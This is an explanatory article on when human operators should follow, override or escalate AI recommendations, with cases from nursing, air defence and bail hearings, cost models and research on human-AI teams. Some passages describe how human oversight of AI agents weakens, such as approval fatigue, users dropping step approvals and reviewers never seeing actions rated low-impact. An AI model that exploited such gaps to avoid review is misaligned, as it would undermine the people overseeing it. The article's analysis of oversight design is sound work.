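# Overriding, following or escalating AI recommendations that seem wrong

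## What can an operator do when an AI recommendation seems wrong?

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system's output and intervenes when something looks wrong. Hospitals, armed forces, courts and online platforms depend on it, and some laws require it. Much of the work falls to the operator, the person who receives an AI recommendation and must respond to it first, such as a nurse with a sepsis alert, an air-defence officer with a radar track or a moderator with a flagged post. Operators often have little time, and sometimes the recommendation conflicts with other evidence they have.

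Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, refused to act on an AI alert. A few years ago, he was helping out in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to start them. Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he warned that so much fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

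*As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, an earlier article in the Indianapolis business newspaper IBJ, reports that the woman received a slow infusion of fluids instead. The hospital would not discuss the case, so the story relies largely on Hart's word. The alert may have been right, since neither account rules out sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment the protocol prescribed in response to it.

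Hart overrode the AI, meaning he rejected its recommendation and acted on his own judgment. If he had started the fluids despite his doubt, he would have deferred to it. Escalating means passing the decision, or a warning about it, to a person or team with more authority or expertise. Hart had tried that first by taking his concern to the charge nurse, who only repeated the order. The physician who changed the treatment learned of the dispute by overhearing it.

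*Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal story, describes how Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, followed a sepsis alert she was sure was wrong. She believed this because the algorithm took no account of her patient's leukaemia. She drew blood, at some risk of infecting him, and the test came back negative. Beebe said she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. The hospital said it recommended the blood test but did not require it, and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. Beebe acted on her understanding of the rule, which differed from the hospital's.

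Such rules vary considerably, at least as nurses understand them. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24 percent said that AI had prompted them towards choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 31 percent said they could not, and 34 percent needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union campaigns on this issue, so its figures are better evidence of what nurses experience than of how common the problem is.

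Some jobs offer finer choices than following, overriding or escalating. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists six options for air traffic controllers: accept the recommendation, override it, modify it, ask pilots, supervisors or ground staff to verify it, switch off an AI function temporarily, or escalate to technical support. Modifying is a partial override. Asking a supervisor to verify is a mild escalation, since the controller still makes the decision.

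### What happens if nobody acts

An operator may also do nothing, because they haven't finished checking or because three other alerts came in at the same moment. Every institution has a default for that case, whether or not anyone chose it. The main difference between defaults is whether the AI's recommendation waits for approval or is carried out unless someone stops it.

Engineers drew this distinction long before modern AI. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), a study of air traffic control by Dekker and Woods, reproduces a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step five, the machine carries out its suggestion if the human supervisor approves. At step six, it gives the supervisor a limited time to veto before it acts automatically. These arrangements are usually called management by consent and management by exception, respectively.

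Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe two modes of the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system: a semi-automatic mode, in which the system queries and the crew responds, and an automatic mode, in which it engages targets without crew input. This was an older kind of automation than today's AI, but crews still had to decide under time pressure. *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (The Times, 2004) reports that one Patriot crew in the 2003 Iraq war had 60 seconds to decide whether a fast-approaching dot was an Iraqi missile or a friendly bomber. The crew fired and shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both airmen.

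The default matters more when deadlines are short. To act on a doubt, an operator has to notice the conflict, look for more evidence, perhaps reach a superior, and wait for an answer. If the deadline passes first, the default decides the case. With ten minutes available, the operator may finish in nearly every case, and the default hardly matters. With sixty seconds, the operator might finish in only a third of cases (an illustrative figure), and the default would decide the rest, however good the operator's judgment is. Under an approval rule, those unfinished cases end without a launch, so any real missile gets through. Under a veto rule, they end with a launch, which may destroy a friendly aircraft.

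Most operators say they prefer the approval rule, but they do not always want it. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots about cockpit automation that predates current AI, pilots strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure and workload were high, or when the task was not critical. The shift makes sense for trivial tasks, but it is more worrying under time pressure because pilots gave up the approval step when the default decides the most cases.

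An approval rule can also turn into a veto rule without anybody rewriting it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. Users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Others drop the approval step openly. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, new users let the agent proceed without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users did so more often, and also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Replacing approvals with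 interruptions may be reasonable, provided that the user notices the unusual step in time.

The hard part of vetoing any recommendation is deciding when to do it. Dekker and Woods gave working controllers, pilots and dispatchers simulated incidents from a planned air traffic system. In that system, aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Controllers who intervened early had trouble justifying it and faced a surge of work, but waiting for better evidence meant taking over when the situation was already deteriorating.

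### How operators and machines go wrong

A miss is a real danger or error that goes unflagged, while a false alarm is a warning or objection when nothing was wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, gives an example of each in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): a screening system that fails to detect a breast cancer, and a bank's system that flags a legitimate payment as fraud.

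Operators, like the machine, can raise false alarms and miss errors. A nurse raises a false alarm if she objects to a sound sepsis alert, and misses an error if she silently follows a bad one. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which operators gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. Operators who need less evidence before objecting will miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms. Reducing both requires better information or greater skill.

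Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes as discounting an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it still does better than the human alternative. For example, a manager might stop using an algorithm's sales forecasts after one bad month, then make less accurate forecasts without it. The same person can show both failings in the same week, so warning people against trusting machines too much is not a safe general remedy.

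Alarm fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to alerts because most of them prove unimportant. An intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but bedside staff still had to evaluate each one under hospital policy. If staff begin to skim the alerts, the true ones also get less attention.

An authority gradient is a difference in rank that makes a junior person reluctant to challenge a senior one. Hart faced one when the charge nurse repeated the order. A newer nurse might well have started the drip.

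When two judges tend to err on the same cases, their errors are correlated and the second judge adds little protection. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that clinical models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions. A doctor who reads only the same record will probably be wrong where the model is wrong. Hart's check added more protection because he looked at the patient.

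A catastrophic error is a rare error whose harm is very large or cannot be undone, as in the Tornado case. One such error can do more harm than many needless objections that each cause a small inconvenience.

### The parts of an escalation norm

An escalation norm is a written rule or settled expectation about when to escalate, to whom, how fast, and what happens meanwhile. The EDPS observes that many organisations deploy automated systems without clear protocols on when a person should intervene, which leaves operators unsure whether they may challenge an output at all. A complete norm has six parts:

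- The trigger is the sign that obliges or entitles the operator to escalate. For software agents, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) mentions sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence. Dekker and Woods found that a fixed threshold typically comes too early or too late, which is a reason to let an operator's own unease count as well.
- The recipient is a particular person or role, with a substitute for nights and absences.
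- The time limit covers the reply as well as the call. If no answer comes, the norm should also say who is next.
- The interim action is what the operator does while waiting. It acts as the default for the disputed case and can differ from the ordinary one.
- The power of the recipient may extend to cancelling the action, or only to giving advice. When the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied it, the EDPS notes.
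- Feedback goes to the person who raised the doubt: what the recipient decided, and whether the doubt proved right. Without it operators cannot learn which of their suspicions deserve trust.

For Hart's patient, such a norm might have required a nurse who saw evidence of kidney failure to call the emergency physician, who would have to answer within five minutes. Until then, the nurse would take vital signs and prepare the line but give no large dose of fluid. The physician could set the protocol aside, and the nurse would later hear whether the patient had sepsis. This procedure would not have required a better algorithm or depended on who was standing nearby.

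For AI agents, the most disputed part of escalation is what should trigger it, because a person cannot seriously review every step. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This lets reviewers focus on the cases that need them, but no reviewer will see a mistaken action that the system rates as low-impact and certain.

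### Three positions on who should decide

Many clinicians hold that the person on the scene should make the final decision. The *Right to Override Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would make this view law in health care. It defines an override as a decision contrary to the system's output. Employers would have to allow a timely override whenever the professional, acting within their scope of practice, judged it appropriate for the patient, and could not punish them for it. The argument for the bill is that the professional can see things the system may miss, such as a patient's catheter, and is responsible for what happens next. The bill would also bar employers, with some exceptions, from sharing data on an individual's overrides. This would protect staff from pressure but could make it harder to find out whose overrides help patients.

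A rival view is that operators should normally follow the better predictor, even when they feel sure it is wrong. The best evidence for this comes from bail hearings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, suggests how good and bad overriders differ, based on a sample of 62 judges. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges and aggravating conditions. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. Extra information helps only judges who can tell which parts matter. Emergency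 rooms differ from bail hearings because a nurse can sometimes see a plain physical fact that contradicts the protocol. A rule to "normally" follow the better predictor allows an override in such cases.

The third position is that operators can't check AI recommendations as reliably as policies assume, so safety has to come from the institution. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and compared their requirements with research on how people use algorithms. Green concludes that the vast majority of this research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Green also argues that the policies cause harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts blame to a low-ranking employee. Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in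 writing, show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works, and win public approval before using the system. Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires, so an operator who checks well this year may check badly later.

Green does not want to abolish human checks, and doing so would hardly be possible. An agency can reject a bad system before buying it, but even a good system will sometimes be wrong about a particular patient, and someone treating that patient has to decide what fluids to give.

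## When does overriding, deferring or escalating cost least?

The least harmful response to a doubtful recommendation depends on how likely the AI is to be wrong and how bad each kind of mistake would be. When there is nobody to ask, the choice depends on three quantities: p, the chance that the AI is wrong, given that the operator has objected; F, the loss from following a wrong recommendation; and R, the loss from rejecting a right one.

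Deferring costs pF on average, because the operator loses F only when the AI is wrong. Overriding costs (1 − p)R. Overriding is therefore cheaper whenever pF exceeds (1 − p)R, which rearranges to:

p > R / (R + F)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, and the operator should override only when the AI is more likely wrong than right. If following a wrong recommendation is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to about 9 percent, so the operator can be right to override an AI that is probably correct.

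Doctors have long reasoned this way about whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) use the same kind of threshold and credit it to a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer.

### How often an objection is right

The share of the operator's objections that are correct, p, depends on the operator's skill and on the base rate, which is how often the AI is wrong. In an invented example, an AI makes 10,000 recommendations and 2 percent of them are wrong. The operator objects to 60 percent of the 200 wrong ones and 10 percent of the 9,800 right ones. That makes 120 correct objections and 980 mistaken ones, so p is 120 out of 1,100, or about 11 percent.

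This operator is six times as likely to object to a wrong recommendation as to a right one. Even so, about eight in nine objections are mistaken, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.5 percent, the same operator would look worse, because only 30 of 1,025 objections, or 3 percent, would be correct. At an error rate of 10 percent, 600 of 1,500 objections, or 40 percent, would be correct. A manager who sees that most objections are mistaken can't conclude from this that the operator has poor judgment or that the objections are worthless.

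The base rate can also change during a task. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 sessions of AI coding agents and 950 runs of a separate agent benchmark. In both sets, a statistical model that included the agent's earlier errors predicted later ones better than one that ignored them. The analysis was exploratory and the error labels were provisional, but a plausible explanation is that an agent that misreads a file bases its later steps on the misreading. An operator who has just caught an error should therefore assume a higher p for the next few steps.

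### Adding a reviewer

Now suppose the operator can pass the disputed case to a reviewer, whose decision is final. The reviewer rejects wrong recommendations at rate s and upholds right ones at rate t. Each review costs c in effort and delay. Escalating then costs, on average:

p(1 − s)F + (1 − p)(1 − t)R + c

The first term covers wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and the second covers right ones that the reviewer rejects. Take F = 100, R = 10, s = 0.8, t = 0.9 and c = 1. If the operator defers in all 1,100 disputed cases, the 120 wrong recommendations cost 12,000. If the operator overrides every time, the 980 right ones cost 9,800. If the operator escalates every time, the reviewer accepts 24 wrong recommendations (2,400) and rejects 98 right ones (980), and the reviews cost 1,100. The total is 4,480, less than half the cost of overriding.

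The operator never questioned the other 80 wrong recommendations. These add 8,000 to the loss under any rule for disputed cases, which is almost two-thirds of the loss that remains with escalation. A flawless reviewer who worked for free could reduce the loss by at most another 4,480, and helping operators notice more errors could reduce it by more than that.

With these losses and this reviewer, escalation is cheapest when p lies between about 2.5 and 28 percent. Below that range the doubt is too weak to justify a review, and the operator should defer. Above it, the AI is so likely to be wrong that the reviewer would reinstate too many bad recommendations, and the operator should override. Changing one assumption at a time shows how easily the answer can flip:

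| Change to the example | Defer | Override | Escalate | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 9,800 | 4,480 | Escalate |
| Review costs 6 instead of 1 | 12,000 | 9,800 | 9,980 | Override |
| F is 20 instead of 100 | 2,400 | 9,800 | 2,560 | Defer |
| F is 1,000 instead of 100 | 120,000 | 9,800 | 26,080 | Override |
| Reviewer catches 30 percent of errors instead of 80 | 12,000 | 9,800 | 10,480 | Override |
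| AI is wrong 0.5 percent of the time instead of 2 | 3,000 | 9,950 | 2,620 | Escalate |

Escalation still leads to the smallest loss while F is between about 22 and 322. Below 22, a wrong recommendation does too little harm to justify a review. Above 322, the errors the reviewer misses do so much harm that the operator would lose less by rejecting every doubtful recommendation. In this example, very high stakes therefore favour stopping the action without asking a superior, although high stakes are a common reason to ask one.

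Delay raises c, and once c passes about 5.8 the operator does better to override at once. The answer may also come too late, in which case the institution's default applies. A late case then has the same cost as overriding if the default holds the action back, or as deferring if the default lets it go ahead, plus the cost of the wasted review. In the original example, escalating remains better than overriding at once until about 83 percent of replies come late if the default is to hold the action, or about 62 percent if the default is to let it proceed. A slow reviewer is therefore still worth asking in many cases, provided that nothing harmful happens in the meantime.

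### One approval or two

How much a reviewer helps also depends on how the institution combines the two judgments. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of screening investment projects when every judge sometimes errs. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both judges approve it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. If each judge approves a given kind of project with probability a, the hierarchy accepts it with probability a² and the polyarchy with probability a(2 − a). The hierarchy therefore blocks more bad projects than the polyarchy, but also more good ones.

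The two systems differ only when the judges disagree, since each system accepts a project that both judges like and rejects one that neither likes. The better choice therefore depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth accepting on average. Sah and Stiglitz show that if good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, the polyarchy does better when a judge is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one.

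An escalation norm often works as a polyarchy, though it may look like a hierarchy because the case goes up to someone senior. In the example, a recommendation takes effect if the operator doesn't object, or if the operator objects and the reviewer upholds the recommendation, so only two rejections can stop it. Sah and Stiglitz make the same point about vetoes, that a system that rejects only what both judges veto is equivalent to one in which either judge can approve.

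Under that arrangement, 52 percent of wrong recommendations and 99 percent of right ones take effect. If both people must approve instead, the operator's objection is final, and the reviewer also checks everything the operator accepts. Assuming their errors are independent, 8 percent of wrong recommendations and 81 percent of right ones then take effect. Across all 10,000 recommendations, requiring both approvals costs 29,120, compared with 12,480 for escalating objections. Most of the extra cost comes from rejecting right recommendations and from reviewing the 8,900 that the operator accepted.

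Irreversible actions change that result, because F becomes very large while a needless refusal may cost little. Once F passes about 290, requiring approval from both the operator and the reviewer costs less than escalating objections. At F = 1,000, requiring both approvals costs 43,520 and escalating objections costs 106,080. Irreversible actions should therefore need both approvals, so that an operator's objection stops the action even if the reviewer disagrees. At F = 1,000, a reviewer could safely overrule objections only by catching about 94 percent of the wrong recommendations that reached them.

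This argument depends on the ratio of the losses, not just on whether they are irreversible. An air-defence crew can't undo firing at a friendly aircraft or letting a real missile through. If F and R are both 1,000, the threshold for overriding is 50 percent, so an operator whose objections are right 11 percent of the time should not override. The case for restraint is strongest when the operator can still take the action later.

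Requiring a second approval may also make the first approver less careful. When Sah and Stiglitz let judges choose how strict to be, those in a hierarchy chose to be less strict than those in a polyarchy, partly because the first judge knows that someone else will check. If the operator in the example relaxed and stopped only 30 percent of wrong recommendations instead of 60, 28 wrong ones would pass both checks instead of 16. That is still far fewer than would pass with one approval.

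More approvals also take more work. Sah and Stiglitz's later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), weighs the gain from further evaluations against their cost to find the best size for each kind of organisation. Adjusting the AI is another way to change the balance of errors. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that developers can set a machine learning model to favour misses or false alarms, whereas people are hard to train to a particular mix of errors. An institution could make its AI more cautious about irreversible actions before adding another human approver.

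### When the judges make the same mistakes

All these figures depend on the assumption, which Sah and Stiglitz also made, that people err independently. Correlated errors reduce the benefit. If the reviewer relies on the same incomplete record as the AI, s falls, and in the original example escalation loses its advantage over overriding once s drops below about 36 percent.

The reviewer may also overlook the same cases as the operator, which makes it less effective to require both to approve a recommendation. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors would reject 160 of the 200 wrong recommendations, while the operator would stop 120. If the two people's errors are independent, 16 wrong recommendations get past both. If the reviewer's 160 include all of the operator's 120, 40 get past both, even though the reviewer is just as accurate.

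Adding more reviewers of the same kind does little to solve this. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for panels whose members share biases. If the biases of k judges have correlation ρ, the panel removes bias as well as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent judges would. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Their random errors still average out, so their verdicts become more consistent but stay almost as biased as one judge's. An outsider could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

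Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly errors were correlated in 28 language models. The models approved or rejected items in four tasks, including checking facts and reviewing code. When one model judged the same item several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, and taking the majority of three answers barely helped. The average correlation between openly available models from different families was still about 0.6. Asking a second AI from another company is therefore a better check than asking the same AI again, but the second AI's errors are far from independent of the first's.

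Li and Hai's results also suggest setting the number of required approvals according to how serious each kind of error is before accounting for correlations between errors. Doing the first step alone, with errors treated as independent, produced about 82 percent of the total improvement over simple majority voting. Accounting for the correlations produced the other 18 percent. These were panels of AI systems working on benchmarks, so the split may be different for human reviewers.

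### Passing hard problems upward

The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer has time for every case. In his 2000 model of knowledge hierarchies, the economist Luis Garicano examines who should handle which problems when experts' time is scarce. Teaching every worker to solve every problem would be expensive, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to an expert. Experts learn the rare problems and spend their time only on what workers could not solve. The best division depends on how hard it is to learn and to communicate. The easier it is to ask for help, the less workers need to know themselves.

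The number of operators one expert reviewer can support depends on how often those operators object. Suppose each operator in the example handles 100 recommendations a day, and so raises 11 objections. If each review takes ten minutes, a reviewer with an eight-hour day can serve about four operators. If the operators made half as many mistaken objections but caught just as many errors, the same reviewer could serve nearly eight. Training operators can therefore save reviewers' time even if the operators catch no more errors than before.

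The review cost c therefore rises with the reviewer's workload. When a reviewer is busy, each new objection delays the others, including the urgent ones. An operator who considers only their own case will escalate too often.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, survey later work that applies the model to wages, firm growth and international trade. They call the evidence young but say it has supported many of the model's main predictions. Oversight of AI differs from the model in one respect. Garicano's workers know when they can't solve a problem, so every hard problem reaches someone who might solve it. The operator in the example didn't realize that 80 of the recommendations were wrong, and no expert saw them.

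### When the system hands over the case

An AI system may be able to flag some of those cases itself. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, an approach now called the reject option. If a human check costs a fraction d of what an error costs, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − d. If an error costs four times as much as a check, the threshold is 75 percent.

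Current language models do not reliably follow such a rule by default. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation, telling each how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asking whether it would act or escalate. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to escalate once the stated accuracy passed about 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only above 91 percent. Neither threshold is wrong in itself, but a company that swapped one model for the other would unintentionally change its escalation policy.

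The models also misjudged their own accuracy and were overconfident in 66 percent of the comparisons. Telling GPT-5-mini the cost of an error and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct choices from 65 to 87 percent. Another model, trained to work through the cost calculation, scored close to 100 percent when it was given the accuracy figure, but about 84 percent without it, because it made up an estimate. A system that applies the rule correctly can still escalate the wrong cases if its p is wrong.

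Chow's rule treats the human check as a fixed cost, but people make mistakes too. Learning to defer, a method that Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes this into account. The system estimates how likely the human is to be right about a particular case and hands the case over if that chance exceeds its own. (The name can confuse: an operator who defers follows the machine, whereas a system that defers hands the decision to a person.)

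Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that this method has a limit when the human can see something the system can't. The part that assigns cases has only the system's own data, so it must use the human's average accuracy on cases that look alike in those data. For example, two patients may have identical electronic records, but one has a dialysis catheter that a nurse can see. The nurse may be much better than the AI on that patient and no better on the other, but the system has to treat both the same way. This is a strong reason to let operators escalate on their own initiative even when the AI already hands over its uncertain cases.

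Confidence can also mislead when conditions change. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to missing data from uncertainty due to a changing world. In tests on film ratings, online shopping and hospital records, holding back the least confident predictions improved accuracy almost steadily when the problem was missing data. Holding them back failed on film ratings from a later period when confidence was measured by the number of past observations, because plenty of old data produced high confidence scores even though tastes had since changed. Other measures, such as disagreement among several models, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

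### Where to send limited human attention

If reviewers can check only some cases, sending them those in which the AI is most likely to be wrong can waste their time, as Shah and colleagues show. They prove that the value of asking a reviewer equals the average loss from sticking with the original action after hearing the answer. If no possible answer would change the action, that value is zero, however much the reviewer knows.

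In the worked example, a disputed recommendation still has a 2.6 percent chance of being wrong after the reviewer upholds it. With F at 100, the threshold for overriding is 9 percent, so the operator should now follow the recommendation, and the review has changed the decision. With F at 1,000, the threshold is only 1 percent, so the operator should reject the recommendation even if the reviewer upholds it, and asking for a review can't change the decision.

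Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays read by an AI and five radiologists. When false positives and false negatives were given equal weight, a radiologist's reading tended to have more estimated value for the decision when it added more information. When false positives were given five times the weight, the radiologists' information was unchanged but rarely mattered to the decision. Review had no estimated value in about 97 percent of the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed most. A hospital that sent its strongest disagreements to a specialist would have spent nearly all of that effort on cases where the treatment stayed the same.

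It also matters whether the reviewer can fix the error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI answers by the chance of error multiplied by how fixable the error is and how much harm it would do, divided by the cost of review. On a benchmark of 720 answers, half of them wrong, reviewers could check one in five. Ranking by risk alone found about 43 errors that could be repaired from the available evidence, and the new ranking found about 102. But the new ranking favoured simple wrong numbers and left unchecked every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. Weighted by severity, the errors it left unreviewed were worse than those left by ranking on risk alone. The researchers, who work for the company Tynapse, planted the errors and set the repair rules themselves. Their ranking could be dangerous for catastrophic errors, because a reviewer who can't correct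 a bad recommendation may still be able to stop it.

Reviewers may not need to examine the whole case either. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence. AI assessments of all ten, combined with human judgments on three, predicted each paper's average review score nearly as accurately as human judgments on all ten. Human judgments helped most on aspects where people's opinions varied in ways that the AI failed to track and that affected the final score. Choosing the aspects with the largest gap between human and AI scores worked much worse, because an AI that is always too generous by the same amount is easy to correct. The human judgments came from an AI's reading of existing reviews, so the result probably looks better than it would in practice.

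An institution that runs several AI systems also has to divide its human checks among them. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that learns which tasks benefit most from another human check and assigns more checks to them. It matched the accuracy of dividing checks equally with up to 22.7 percent fewer human labels.

### Where the rule breaks down

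The biggest practical problem is that nobody knows p. An institution can estimate it from past objections, but only if it later finds out which ones were right. Overrides often prevent this. If a nurse refuses to give a drug, nobody learns what the drug would have done. Estimating p for rare errors is even harder, because a system may run for years without producing enough of them. Studies of operators' skill and reviewers' accuracy can supply rough values for other jobs, but those values may not apply to the job in question.

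A rough value is often enough. In the original example, escalation costs least for any p between about 2.5 and 28 percent, so the operator doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 5 or 20 percent. Precision matters only near the ends of that range. F can also vary about fifteenfold before the answer changes. Li and Hai recommend a similar approach for voting rules when the costs are uncertain, which is to find the rules that remain best across the plausible range.

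The formulas also assign no loss to an override when the AI was wrong. But an operator can correctly reject a bad recommendation and then do something worse. A nurse who rightly rejects a drug the AI recommended still has to choose a treatment. If the alternative is uncertain, the loss from overriding should include the operator's own errors, which makes deferring and escalating look better by comparison.

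Losses may also fall on different people. If a nurse expects discipline for a mistaken override, her personal R is higher than the hospital's. If that fear raises it from 10 to 30, her threshold for overriding rises from 9 to 23 percent, and an objection with an 11 percent chance of being right no longer seems worth acting on. Her decision is sensible given the discipline she expects, but the patient is harmed if her objection was right.

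People disagree about how to weigh some losses, such as how many delayed treatments would justify preventing one death, or how much risk to a crew is acceptable to protect civilians. Averages can also hide what matters most, since a small chance of a massacre and a steady stream of minor harms may have the same expected loss. But any rule for overriding an AI implies a weighting, even if the institution never states one. If operators may override only when the AI is more likely wrong than right, the rule treats following a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one as equally bad. If they may stop an action on a 1 percent chance of error, it treats the first mistake as 99 times worse than the second. Calculating this ratio gives people something specific to debate, even if they can't agree on what it should be.

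## Can operators tell when the AI is wrong?

The operator in the worked example objected to 60 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones. Real people often do much worse. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice was right in 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of all trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. These figures imply that participants rejected about 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the right advice. They were therefore only 1.4 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, compared with six times in the worked example. They responded correctly to the advice in about 64 percent of trials. Always following it would have raised that to 75 percent.

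The experiment also varied how the AI presented its advice. This changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so much of the loss probably came from how people used the advice.

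People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was 73 percent accurate on two tasks. In telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, people were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own score. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. The pattern is a problem for human oversight, since an institution has most reason to adopt an AI that outperforms its staff, and those staff are the least likely to improve on it.

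Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. An update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds almost the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better, people alone or the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data with only limited human checks, so some figures may be wrong. The agreement with the 2024 review is still striking because the two reviews share almost no studies.

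*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the 2024 review, argues that researchers should test how people learn to work with AI. This is a fair objection to treating the averages as fixed, because an operator who is told whether each override was right might improve over months, which a short experiment can't measure.

### Doctors and language models

Professionals can gain little from access to an AI that performs better than they do. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. The model alone scored 16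 percentage points higher than the unaided group.

A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), had more encouraging results. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They adopted the AI's answer 64 percent of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 35 percent of the time when it was wrong and they were right.

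These physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they probably did worse than the AI would have done alone. The AI was right on about 88 percent of the 192 questions for which the researchers report enough detail to calculate its accuracy.

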